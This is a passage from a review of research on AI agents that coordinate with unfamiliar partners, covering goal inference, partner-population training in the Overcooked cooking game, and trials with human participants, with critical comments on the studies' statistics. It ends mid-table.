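Wang and colleagues tested the method in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. Two agents that used it finished in 35.3 steps on average, compared with 37.6 for agents that had the same starting probabilities but never updated them, and 50.4 for agents that updated from uniform starting probabilities. With two agents, most of the benefit came from sensible starting probabilities, and updating them by watching the partner added a little. Updating helped more with three agents, which took 34.5 steps with it and 41.3 without. It also helped in a kitchen split by a counter, where neither agent could make a salad alone and both had to settle on the same order of assembly. Agents that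 didn't update often got stuck there, one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down.

The advantage was smaller with unfamiliar partners. Paired with the other kinds of agent in the study, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps, compared with 48.8 for the version with uniform starting probabilities and 50.0 for the version that never updated. Bayesian Delegation did help poor partners. Two greedy agents, which ignored each other, took 71.1 steps, but a greedy agent paired with one using Bayesian Delegation took 58.9.

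Wang and colleagues also asked 45 people to watch six scenes of two agents cooking and judge what each agent was doing. Bayesian Delegation's inferences matched their judgments better than the four alternatives' did, although it wasn't trained on human data. The participants only watched, so the study doesn't show whether the method would work beside a human cook.

### Combining actions with instructions

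People also say what they want, but they usually leave out details. Suppose the stranger puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, but the plates suggest three of each. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that makes this kind of inference.

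CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal, makes a plan for both themselves and the assistant, and sometimes mentions part of that plan. For each possible goal and plan, it calculates how probable the person's actions are, using exp(βQ) with a range of values for β. A language model then estimates how probable the person's words would be if they were describing a part of that plan. Multiplying the two gives

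new b(goal, plan) ∝ b(goal, plan) × P(action | plan) × P(words | plan)

The assistant leaves its own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, it might take its own idleness as a sign that the person wanted something that required no help. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, given its remaining uncertainty. In one test problem, a simulated person asked for a red door to be unlocked, but there were two red doors. CLIPS opened the one that led to both gems the person might want.

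Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and 25 household problems such as laying a table. They showed 100 participants 15 gem problems each, and the participants judged what the person wanted and how the assistant should help. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Gem problems | Household problems |
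|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Actions and instructions, human judges | 0.67 | Not tested |

Some problems are ambiguous by design, so nobody could score 1. Only watching the partner did barely better than guessing blindly among four gems, which would score 0.25. The system's beliefs about the goal correlated at 0.93 with the judges' average, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96. For a typical individual judge, the correlations with the same averages were 0.85 and 0.87. GPT-4V, a vision and language model now long out of date, assigned the true goal a probability of 0.29.

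An earlier experiment shows more directly how the words help. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, showed 120 people animations of a human–robot team and asked which gem the team was after. Half the participants also read the human's instruction. The model's estimates again closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.96, and the instruction made the inference faster and more certain.

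These correlations bear on Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. If people share assumptions that let them read each other's goals, "acts roughly well for some goal" seems close to one of them, at least in a maze with four gems. But the model could agree with spectators and still be wrong about the person acting, because both could misjudge a biased or confused person in the same way. Other methods took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS in the gem problems, but this doesn't show that CLIPS infers people's goals correctly either, because the partner being helped was a program that planned for both players, much as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS also considers every possible goal and plan in turn, which becomes impractical when there are many, and it can't ask a question when it is unsure.

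### Showing people the helper's guess

If people could see what a helper thought they wanted, they might correct a wrong guess early. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this with 313 people and included 279 of them in the analysis. Each participant controlled a worker who had to walk to one of four stations. An AI fetcher had to work out which station, collect the matching tool and bring it there.

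Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the rest. This is almost exactly the earlier update with β = 3, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. When two stations were equally likely, one step away from only one of them raised the other's probability above 95%, the level at which the fetcher committed to a station.

One group never saw which stations the fetcher had not ruled out, another always saw this, and a third could see it by pressing a button. The groups didn't differ significantly in number of steps (p = 0.97) or time taken (p = 0.93). Mental effort was also similar.

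The evidence is thin for the claim in the paper's subtitle that sharing these beliefs boosts people's perception of the collaboration. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11). The claim rests on participants' written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Of the participants who saw no guesses, 36% expressed confusion about the fetcher, while 49% of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to influence it. The display probably changed how people thought about their partner, which is not quite the same as making the collaboration feel better. It may have had little room to improve performance because participants were already asked to walk in a way that made their goal easy to read.

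### Goals that only partly overlap

So far, the helper and its partner have wanted the same thing, but their goals may differ. A robot working for one flatmate in a shared kitchen, for example, has to decide when it is worth joining in with another who is cooking. In the fruit-picking game that Taylor-Davies and colleagues used, an agent can pick small fruit alone but needs a partner for large fruit, which is always worth more. A fruit is worth going for if the agent wants it and can either pick it alone or count on a partner who wants it too. An agent can fail by chasing fruit it doesn't want, by waiting beside a large fruit for help that won't come, or by ignoring a partner who would have helped.

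The GRILL method separates choosing a goal from reaching it. It first learns by imitation how agents reach each goal, sorting recorded behaviour into goals without labels. It then learns by trial and reward which goal to choose with a given partner. In the fruit game, GRILL went for worthwhile fruit more than 90% of the time, whether the two agents' goals overlapped fully, partly or not at all. The three methods it was compared with often chased unwanted fruit or waited for help that never came. GRILL earned more than all three, but was slightly more likely to pass up a chance to cooperate.

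Taylor-Davies and colleagues also varied how clearly partners displayed their goals, to see when predicting a partner's actions helps. Adding these predictions to GRILL raised its average return by 5.5% when the display was clear, by 95% when it was very noisy, and by 143% when there was none. The experiments used two small grid worlds and no people. GRILL also assumes that all agents pursue a given goal in the same way, so it doesn't account for the differences in habits that make strangers hard to predict.

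### When the reward is unknown

The methods above choose from a list of goals. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the partner's reward vary continuously, as a mixture of known components with unknown weights. In the paper's version of the strategy game StarCraft, the components were keeping one's own side healthy and damaging the enemy.

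They trained helpers with simulated partners that had many different weights, and gave each helper its partner's weights as an input. They also recorded how agents with known weights behave. When a helper meets a new partner, it compares the partner's behaviour with these recordings, estimates the weights from the closest matches, and uses the policy for that estimate, without further training. Watching a partner isn't enough to determine what it wants, so the method assumes that a partner who acts like an agent trained for a certain reward wants that reward.

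On one StarCraft map, this helper played with 11 kinds of partner and outscored the other helpers with nine of them. It averaged 2.31 points. A helper that always played aggressively averaged 2.07, and the best helper trained on many rewards without inferring the current one averaged 1.80. In a simpler chasing game where partners changed their goals every 20 rounds, this helper adapted within 5 to 10 rounds of training or play.

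All of the partners were programs, and several came from the same family of learning methods as the recordings. The proof that the helper reaches the best policy also assumes unlimited recordings and observations. In a kitchen, a robot helper of this kind might learn how a stranger weighs speed against tidiness, if its designer had included both in the reward. It wouldn't discover that the stranger is avoiding garlic for a guest's sake unless the reward also included garlic.

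## Training with varied partners and varied tasks

A developer can also prepare a robot to work with strangers by training a single policy with many simulated partners until it can cope with all of them. Most research on this approach uses the cooking game Overcooked. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use the game to study zero-shot coordination. Almost all of these papers vary the partners but keep the kitchen the same.

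### The rules of Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* introduced the research version of the game. At every step, each of the two cooks can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Under the rules in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021), the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a plate and serve it. Each soup earns a shared reward of 20. According to the players' instructions in *CooT* (2025), the cooks can't occupy the same square, so each can block the other.

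There are five standard kitchens, or layouts:

- Cramped Room is one small shared space, where the main problem is avoiding collisions.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks work in separate areas. One is better placed to deliver soup, and the other is closer to the onions.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow path around a central obstacle. Cooks who go round in opposite directions bump into each other.
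- In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the room and neither cook can make soup alone, so they have to pass things across.
- Counter Circuit is a longer ring. Cooks can carry onions round it in either direction or pass them over the counter in the middle.

Agents trained by self-play do badly here with people, for the reasons already described. Zhao and colleagues mention agents that only used one pot and stood waiting for soup from it while their human partner filled the others.

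### Building a population and freezing it

The usual remedy is to train a partner population, freeze it so that its members stop learning, and then train a new agent, the cooperator, to maximise its average return with them:

J(π_C) = average over i of J(π_C, πᵢ)

Here π_C is the cooperator's policy and πᵢ is the policy of partner i. The resulting policy is a best response to a partner drawn at random from the population. Because the partners are frozen, the cooperator has to do all the adapting. When a whole population learns together instead, its members drift towards the same way of playing, as Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) explain in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*.

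Their own method, fictitious co-play, creates variety with little effort. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds, and saved a copy of each before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. Different seeds can lead to different conventions, such as who steps left when two cooks meet, and the saved copies of each agent differ in skill.

Training with unskilled partners helped a great deal. Strouse and colleagues tested cooperators in five kitchens with a human proxy, a program fitted to recordings of people playing, and counted the soups delivered per game. With this partner, a cooperator trained with all the saved copies delivered 10.6 soups, while one trained only with the finished agents delivered 4.7. With partners that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. When the unskilled copies were left out, varying the partners' network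 designs raised deliveries with the human proxy from 4.7 to 7.0, but it added nothing when they were included. A finished agent rarely stands idle or leaves a plate somewhere odd, so a cooperator that trains only with finished agents gets little practice at dealing with either.

### Different moves, same strategy

Fictitious co-play leaves the variety of conventions to chance. Zhao and colleagues instead reward the population for being varied. Their method, maximum-entropy population-based training, averages the partners' policies in each state s and measures the entropy of the average:

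population entropy = H(π̄(· | s)), where π̄ = (π₁ + … + πₙ)/n

In practice, a partner earns a bonus of −α log π̄(a | s) for taking action a, so actions that the population rarely takes earn more. Suppose two partners reach a fork in Coordination Ring. If both always go clockwise, the entropy of their average policy there is 0. It rises to 0.69 if one always goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, but also if each tosses a coin, so the bonus can produce erratic partners as well as partners with distinct habits. Zhao and colleagues wanted both, and their populations seem to contain both. The pairs they filmed followed similar routines without the bonus, whereas with it one cook would throw an onion into a random spot or pass two plates in a row.

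Zhao and colleagues also changed how the cooperator trains, ranking partners by how poorly it does with them and drawing the difficult ones more often. Suppose one policy earns 200 with an easy partner and 0 with a difficult one, while another earns 90 with each. If both partners appear equally often, the first policy has the higher average, 100 to 90. If the difficult partner appears two thirds of the time, the first policy averages only 67, while the second still averages 90.

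Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) object in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that partners can act differently and still share a strategy. Two cooks may divide the work in the same way but walk to the pot by different routes. Any measure based on their actions counts them as different, even though a cooperator that suits one will also suit the other. In a small test game called Blind Bandits, two players each make a series of left-or-right choices without seeing the other's. Many compatible plans lead to one good ending, but only one plan leads to the other. A method that rewarded differences in actions typically filled its population with partners whose plans led to the first ending, leaving no partner for anyone who preferred the second.

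### Partners that cannot work together

Sarkar and colleagues therefore measure difference by incompatibility. Their method, CoMeDi, adds partners one at a time. Each new partner πₙ should score well with itself and badly with π\*, whichever existing partner suits it best:

maximise J(πₙ, πₙ) − α J(πₙ, π\*)

In Blind Bandits with α = 1, a second partner gains nothing by copying the first one's ending, because the two terms cancel. Training reliably pushes the second partner to the other ending.

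This objective also rewards sabotage. A new partner can keep the old strategy and add a handshake, such as putting a plate down in a strange place at the start. If the other cook picks up the plate, the partner treats that cook as a copy of itself, and the two make soup as usual. If not, the partner stops working, so it scores very low with π\* although it has learned no new way to cook.

CoMeDi discourages this sabotage with mixed-play. Some training games begin with a random mixture of moves from games the partner plays with a copy of itself and games it plays with π\*. At a random moment, without notice, the partner starts playing only with its copy and earns the normal reward. It can no longer infer from a missed handshake that it will be rewarded for failing, so sabotage risks lowering its reward.

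Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed-play in a game where two players move along a line of five positions. Both must move at every step, and they score by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a heavy penalty. Without mixed-play, the second partner stepped off in 16% of games with the first. With a moderate amount, it never stepped off, and it scored a perfect 2.0 when paired with itself. The two partners also did well with different hand-written players. The first scored 1.37 with a player that favoured the right and 0.38 with one that favoured the left, while the second scored 0.13 with the right-favouring player and 1.38 with the left-favouring one. With too much mixed-play, the second partner began to copy the first and played identically in 24% of games.

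### A model that generates partners

A population of eight or thirty cooks leaves gaps between its members. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, fill these gaps with a method called GAMMA:

1. Record games between members of a population, or between people.
2. Train an encoder, which condenses a player's game into a short list of numbers z, together with a decoder, which predicts that player's next action from z and the game so far. The training also keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve.
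3. Before each of the cooperator's training games, draw a random z from that curve and let the decoder play as the partner.

The list z stands for a style of play. Values between those of two recorded cooks can produce new cooks who resemble both, so the supply of partners is unlimited.

A little human data can guide which partners are generated. Liang and colleagues assume that a developer has only 20 to 50 recorded human games, too few to train a good model from scratch. They train the model on simulated cooks, adjust it slightly on the human games, and compute the average z of those games. They then draw partners from a bell curve centred on that average instead of on zero. The curve keeps its width, so the partners stay varied but cluster around styles that people use. However, if half the recorded people walk clockwise and half anticlockwise, the average may not describe anyone.

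Liang and colleagues built generative models from populations made with fictitious co-play, maximum entropy and CoMeDi. When paired with a human proxy, cooperators trained on the models outscored those trained on the original populations, most clearly in the kitchens that allow the most strategies. Liang and colleagues left out methods that train with a human proxy, because a cooperator trained with one proxy can exploit another. The simulated tests therefore don't measure the benefit of adding human data.

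The model also lacks strategies that are missing from the population it was trained on. One kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, offers tomato soup as well as onion soup, and the wrong ingredient can ruin a pot. CoMeDi's population never learned to use tomatoes there, and the generative model trained on that population never used them either. Liang and colleagues attribute the population's failure to CoMeDi's bias against partners whose strategies, played together, leave the game in a state that nobody can rescue.

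### Searching for difficult partners

Drawing partners at random wastes training time on those the cooperator already handles well. An adversary, a second learner that looks for partners the cooperator does badly with, could make training more efficient. In a competitive game, it would try to minimise the cooperator's score, as a real opponent would. But in a cooperative cooking game, the partner that minimises the score is one that refuses to cook or gets in the way, and practising with such partners teaches the cooperator little about working with people who share its goal.

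Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, restrict the adversary in two ways. Their method, GOAT, lets it choose only the value of z for a frozen GAMMA model, so every partner resembles cooks who were trying to cooperate. It also rewards the adversary for regret instead of for failure:

regret = J(π_P, π_P) − J(π_P, π_C)

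Here π_P is the chosen partner. Suppose one partner earns 120 with a copy of itself and 20 with the cooperator. Its regret is the difference, 100, so the cooperator can evidently learn to work better with it. A partner that stands in a corner earns nothing with a copy of itself, so its regret can't be above zero and the adversary has no reason to choose it.

The second restriction proved necessary. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that a frozen model trained on cooperative play cannot produce sabotage, but when they trained the adversary to minimise the score, it settled on one region of poor partners, including one that stood still in a corner. When trained to maximise regret instead, it moved from region to region as the cooperator improved. In Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored higher with a human proxy than GAMMA and the three population methods, and it learned faster.

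*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) produces unusual but competent partners without a generative model. The method penalises partners for coming close to certain states, such as a particular square, so that they find another way to do the task. It tends to avoid blocking essential states, such as picking up a plate, because a partner that can't reach them learns nothing useful. The cooperator never sees which states are blocked. It trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself.

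Kang and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid where four agents must each go to a different goal. There are 24 equally good ways to assign the goals.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 990 | 77 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 960 | 128 |
| GAMMA | 943 | 146 |
| E3T | 990 | 131 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 |

E3T trains an agent with a partner that sometimes acts at random, and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions. State blocking uses both techniques too, so they can't by themselves explain its lead over E3T. But in cross-play, its partners had also trained with state blocking and may have been unusually likely to take whichever goal was left.

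### Many kitchens, one partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) vary the task instead of the partner. Their agent trains only with copies of itself, but in a new kitchen every game. A generator takes the walls of a standard layout, scatters pots, plates, onions and delivery points around them, and checks that players can still make soup. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens.

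Jha and colleagues illustrate why training in new kitchens helps with new partners, using a game in which two agents score by standing on different green squares. On a fixed grid, self-play agents learn a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when the partner learned the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every time, that rule is useless, and an agent has to look at where the squares and its partner are. On a grid it had never seen, the cross-environment agent scored 0.931 with new partners, while a perfect agent would have scored 0.955. Fictitious co-play handled new partners fairly well on the grid it trained on but failed when the squares moved.

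In Overcooked, the agent outscored fictitious co-play and E3T with new partners in the five standard kitchens, even though only the other two had trained there. In 100 newly generated kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero. These results fit Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar situations explain most failures with new partners in the original game, since an agent that has practised in many kitchens encounters fewer unfamiliar situations.

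Varied tasks help less when agents must still choose between conventions. Jha and colleagues added a pair of pink squares to their small game, so that the agents could score on either colour as long as both chose the same one. The cross-environment agent's score with new partners fell by more than half, to 0.404 on the fixed grid, though the researchers describe the reduction as slight. Fictitious co-play did worse, at 0.251.

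### Varying both

The first attempt to combine the two kinds of variety failed. Jha and colleagues trained an agent across many kitchens with a partner that acted at random half the time. It scored 28 with new partners in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for the agent trained without the noisy partner. The researchers suspected that so much variation required a larger network and longer training.

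Zhang and colleagues successfully combined varied partners and varied tasks in a method called CECP. They first train several self-play agents, each across many kitchens, and save early, middle and late copies of each, as in fictitious co-play. They freeze these partners and train a cooperator with them, again across many kitchens. The cooperator also has to predict the next state of the game, which depends on what its partner is about to do.

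A foraging game shows what varied partners add to varied tasks. The game has two goals, and its two agents score when both reach the same one and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Jha and colleagues' method coped with new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both were new it scored about half as much as CECP. A rule like "always take the upper goal" works wherever the goals are, which may be why varying their positions doesn't stop agents from settling on such a rule.

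CECP also had the highest average cross-play scores in Overcooked, both in the five standard kitchens and in 100 new ones, and the highest average with human proxies. Its scores fell clearly without the prediction task. A simple classifier could tell from the network's memory whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The cooperator's behaviour also changed with the partner's skill. In one situation, it held an onion near two part-filled pots. It used the nearest pot when the partner was skilled and would probably help fill it, but with a poor partner it preferred the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The comparison with Jha and colleagues' method favours CECP in one respect, because CECP needs a whole population of partners trained across kitchens, while their method needs a single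 agent.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the partners' actions differed within each population. CoMeDi's population was the most varied, at 0.43 on their scale, and CECP's was the least, at 0.30, yet CECP's cooperator did best. This casts doubt on action differences as a guide to good training. The averages also don't show whether some partners are nearly identical. In Forced Coordination, the two most similar partners in the maximum-entropy population differed by only 0.005.

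### People outside the population

Zhao and colleagues prove that if some partner in the population acts almost exactly as a certain person does, the cooperator's score with that person will be at least roughly as high as its lowest score with any partner in the population. But a developer can't check for such a partner without knowing how the person acts, and nobody has shown that any population includes a close match for each person an agent will meet.

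Some gaps in the variety of training partners are easy to predict. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. A fictitious co-play agent ignored this and added onions to the same pot, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners differed in skill and habits, but they all learned from the same reward, so none had preferences beyond that reward. The paper adds partners with preferences that the game doesn't reward, but someone has to think of those preferences first.

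Adding ever more training partners can also make coordination worse. In the discussion of his 2019 argument, Shah pointed out that the more kinds of partner an agent must be robust to, the less well it can coordinate with them. Two people who have to say the same word, "heads" or "tails", can probably manage it, but nobody can do so with an arbitrary agent. Suppose nine people in ten say "heads". An agent that always says "heads" will match 90% of them. An agent trained with partners half of whom say "tails" has no reason to prefer either word, so it may settle on "tails" and match only 10%.

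An agent that can watch its partner for a while recovers some of this loss, as CECP does when it adjusts to skill. The remaining loss then comes mainly from the first few moves, though in a kitchen one of those may be a mistake such as putting an onion in a partner's tomato soup. Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that best-response training may produce a robust but static generalist, which copes with everyone but is poor at maintaining the patterns that make a team work well. They instead give the agent an extra reward for steering play towards patterns that worked for high-scoring teams.

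How often each kind of partner appears in training matters as much as how many kinds there are. A plain average over a population gives a partner who plays bizarrely the same weight as a typical one, and adversarial selection gives more weight to difficult partners, whether or not any person plays that way. Of the methods here, only GAMMA's steering is designed to match the weights to how people play, and it relies on a few dozen recorded games.

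## Trials with real people

Developers build these agents to work with people, so scores with simulated partners are only a first check. In the trials below, participants knew that their goal was to deliver as much soup as possible in Overcooked or score as many points as possible in Hanabi. Researchers have measured the team's score, how helpful people found their partner, and whether people felt that the partner adapted to them. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

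### The first trials

Carroll, Shah and colleagues ran an early trial for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Sixty people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, played the five standard Overcooked kitchens. Each person had one kind of partner throughout. Agents trained with a model of human play scored significantly higher with people than self-play agents did.

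Strouse and colleagues then tested fictitious co-play with 114 people, who played short games with different agents and regularly said which partner they preferred. People scored higher with the fictitious co-play agent than with self-play agents or an agent trained on a human model, and they also preferred it as a partner.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play Hanabi with two partners, a program that followed hand-written rules and an agent trained with other-play. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and rated it higher on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork. With only 29 people, the trial could have missed a moderate difference in score. Still, it shows that people can dislike a partner that loses them few points,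 if any.

The result also tempers the finding from Hu and colleagues' trial with board-game players, where other-play beat self-play. Self-play is a weak baseline in Hanabi. Compared with a competent hand-written program, other-play did not score clearly better, and people felt clearly less positive about it.

### Gains that depend on the kitchen

GAMMA trains a cooperator with partners from a generative model. Liang and colleagues tested it with 80 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They chose the two kitchens that allow the most strategies. Each game lasted 60 seconds, and the nine kinds of agent appeared in random order. The table gives the average score with people.

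| What the agent trained with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Partners generated from that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Partners generated from that population | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Partners generated from that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Model of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
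| Partners generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generated partners, steered towards human styles | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Generated partners raised the score in most comparisons. For the maximum-entropy population, they raised it from 64 to 88 (38%) in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit they raised it by only five points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

The steered version did best in both kitchens, though by less than the paper claims. Liang and colleagues write that it beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%. But the best earlier scores in their table are 76.2 and 85.3, which makes the gains about 20% and 9%. The 9% gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

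The table also shows the reverse of one of Strouse and colleagues' findings. The agent that trained with a model of human play beat the fictitious co-play agent in both kitchens, by 27 points in one and 51 in the other. This may be because Liang and colleagues built their fictitious co-play population from eight self-play agents, while Strouse and colleagues used 32. The human model may also have been better, or the kitchens may have suited it. Whatever the reason, the earlier result doesn't settle whether developers can do without recordings of people.

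Scores could also shift a lot between rounds of testing. In an earlier set of human results, included in the appendix and labelled outdated, the agent trained with partners generated from the fictitious co-play population scored 77.8 in Counter Circuit, compared with 57.9 in the final table. Liang and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is larger than several of the gaps between methods.

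Chaudhary and colleagues used the same two kitchens to test GOAT, their adversarial method, with 40 people from Prolific. Each person played six rounds, one with each kind of agent. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from that of either GAMMA or the maximum-entropy agent.

Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier trial, in which the steered version of GAMMA scored 15 points more than the maximum-entropy agent in that kitchen. The new trial left out the steered version, so GOAT was not compared with the strongest agent from the earlier trial.

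For one comparison, Chaudhary and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, a number that forty people playing one round each with each agent could hardly produce. The calculation probably treated many observations from the same game as independent, which would make every difference look more certain than it was. The large gain in Multi-strategy Counter may well be real, but the p-values are a poor guide to how certain it is.

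### More kitchens and a second person

Kang and colleagues tested state blocking more widely. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each combination of seven methods and five kitchens. They did not know which method they were playing with, and the order varied between people to cancel out practice effects. State blocking had the highest score in all five kitchens, while the other methods did well only in some.

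It also had the fewest collisions per soup delivered and the highest ratings for coordination. The collision measure partly depends on the score, because an agent that delivers twice as much soup while colliding with people just as often has half as many collisions per delivery.

This is the best evidence so far that one method can outperform the others across the standard kitchens. But Kang and colleagues tuned the two main settings of their own method separately for each kitchen, and followed the published implementations for the other methods. Some of their method's lead may therefore come from the extra tuning. They also gave the maximum-entropy method a population of only four partners.

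Sheng and Paleja ran a smaller trial but added a second person. Ten people played alone with an agent, and another 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. Everyone tried the maximum-entropy agent, GAMMA and the new steering agent in three kitchens. The participants were not allowed to speak. The game waited for everyone to move, so the agents could not gain an advantage by acting faster than people.

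The steering agent was significantly better in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size:

| Setting | Steering agent | Maximum-entropy agent | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

In Pipeline, the cooks have to complete a long chain of steps before the first onion reaches a pot. The comparison with GAMMA there had a corrected p-value of 0.0039, the smallest this test can give with ten people. Presumably all ten scored higher with the steering agent, so the result is fairly convincing despite the tiny sample. The lack of a significant difference in the other four settings is weaker evidence, because a trial of ten people or ten pairs can detect only large or very consistent effects.

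GAMMA scored 43 points lower than the maximum-entropy agent in Pipeline, although it had scored higher in both of Liang and colleagues' kitchens. Sheng and Paleja did not test that difference, but it is another sign that a ranking from one kitchen may not hold in another.

Zhang and colleagues tested CECP, which trains with varied partners in varied kitchens, on 73 people from Prolific. Each person played in one kitchen, either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, for one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent. CECP had the highest average score in both kitchens, significantly above all five rivals. Its lead is more impressive because it had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the rivals had trained specifically for them. A household robot would also need to work in unfamiliar kitchens.

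### Twenty games with the same partner

Most of these trials paired a person with an agent for about a minute. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) studied longer partnerships, in which people who cook together can settle into a routine. Participants from Mechanical Turk played 20 episodes of Cramped Room with the same partner. After excluding people who were inactive or had left the page, the researchers had 18 pairs of people and 23 people paired with a self-play agent.

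The human pairs improved steadily. The mixed pairs' scores did not change significantly and stayed well below the 7.5 dishes per episode that the agent delivered with a copy of itself. McDonald and Gonzalez think the human pairs' scores rose because the partners had to develop shared strategies from scratch. The agent could do most of the work alone, so the people paired with it probably kept learning without much effect on the total.

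Over the 20 episodes, people delivered a growing share of the dishes themselves and seemed to prefer this to putting onions in the pot. The total number of dishes delivered stayed flat, so the agent must have been delivering fewer. People had found a role for themselves, but this didn't improve the team's score, so the score alone would not have shown the change.

McDonald and Gonzalez present the experiment as a demonstration of their software, and it doesn't establish what caused the improvement. They recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random. People also get better at the controls with practice. Liang and colleagues found that scores rose as participants played more games, even though their partners kept changing, and about half of those participants had described themselves as Overcooked novices. One could test whether practice explains the improvement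 by giving each person a new human partner after the twentieth episode. The score should drop if the pair had built a shared strategy and hold steady if each player had simply got better at the game.

People may be able to improve with an AI partner despite the flat line in Cramped Room, where the agent had trained only with itself. In the trial of NestRL, whose agent had trained with partners that adapt, people's success rose over five episodes.

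### Score, helpfulness and being adapted to

People often give higher ratings to agents that score higher. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, CECP had the highest scores, and people also rated it better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people gave their ratings straight after a game, and those who have just delivered a lot of soup may judge everything about their partner more kindly.

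The cases where the measures disagree are more informative:

- Liang and colleagues found that people gave the CoMeDi agent high ratings for coordination in Counter Circuit, although it scored 19 points less there than the maximum-entropy agent.
- In Multi-strategy Counter, people rated the agent trained on partners generated from human games more favourably than the one trained with a single model of human play, even though it scored about eight points less.
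- GOAT's 38% gain in score brought no clear gain in comfort. People found it about as frustrating as the other agents.
- Sheng and Paleja's pairs trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents, including the steering agent.

Comments from Liang and colleagues' participants suggest that the score doesn't fully capture how well an agent works with its partner. One person complained that an agent "did everything by himself", ignored the onions they had put on the counter and kept getting in the way. Such an agent can still deliver plenty of soup. As Liang and colleagues point out, people can also make up for a poor partner by doing more of the work themselves. The score counts the soups the two delivered together, so in both cases a high score may not mean that the agent helped.

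An agent may not be adapting to people even when they feel that it is. Another of Liang and colleagues' participants started leaving onions on the counter to save time, saw the agent do the same, and concluded that it had learned from them. The agent could have learned this, since its network has a memory, but it may have been about to use the counter anyway, and nobody checked which was true.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to checking whether an agent adapts to the person it plays with. They found that CECP predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately for people who scored well. In games with people, their classifiers of partner skill gave estimates that loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people said they had. So the agent detected something about the person it was playing with, but the evidence that it then acted differently comes from games with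 simulated partners. A trial could test this with people by wiping the agent's memory halfway through a game and seeing whether the score or the ratings fell, but none of these trials did.

### How far the results carry

The recent trials differ in size, but most share a basic design. The last column of the table counts only differences that the researchers reported as significant.

| Trial | People | Kitchens | Games with each kind of agent | New agent against the maximum-entropy agent |
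|---|---|---|---|---|
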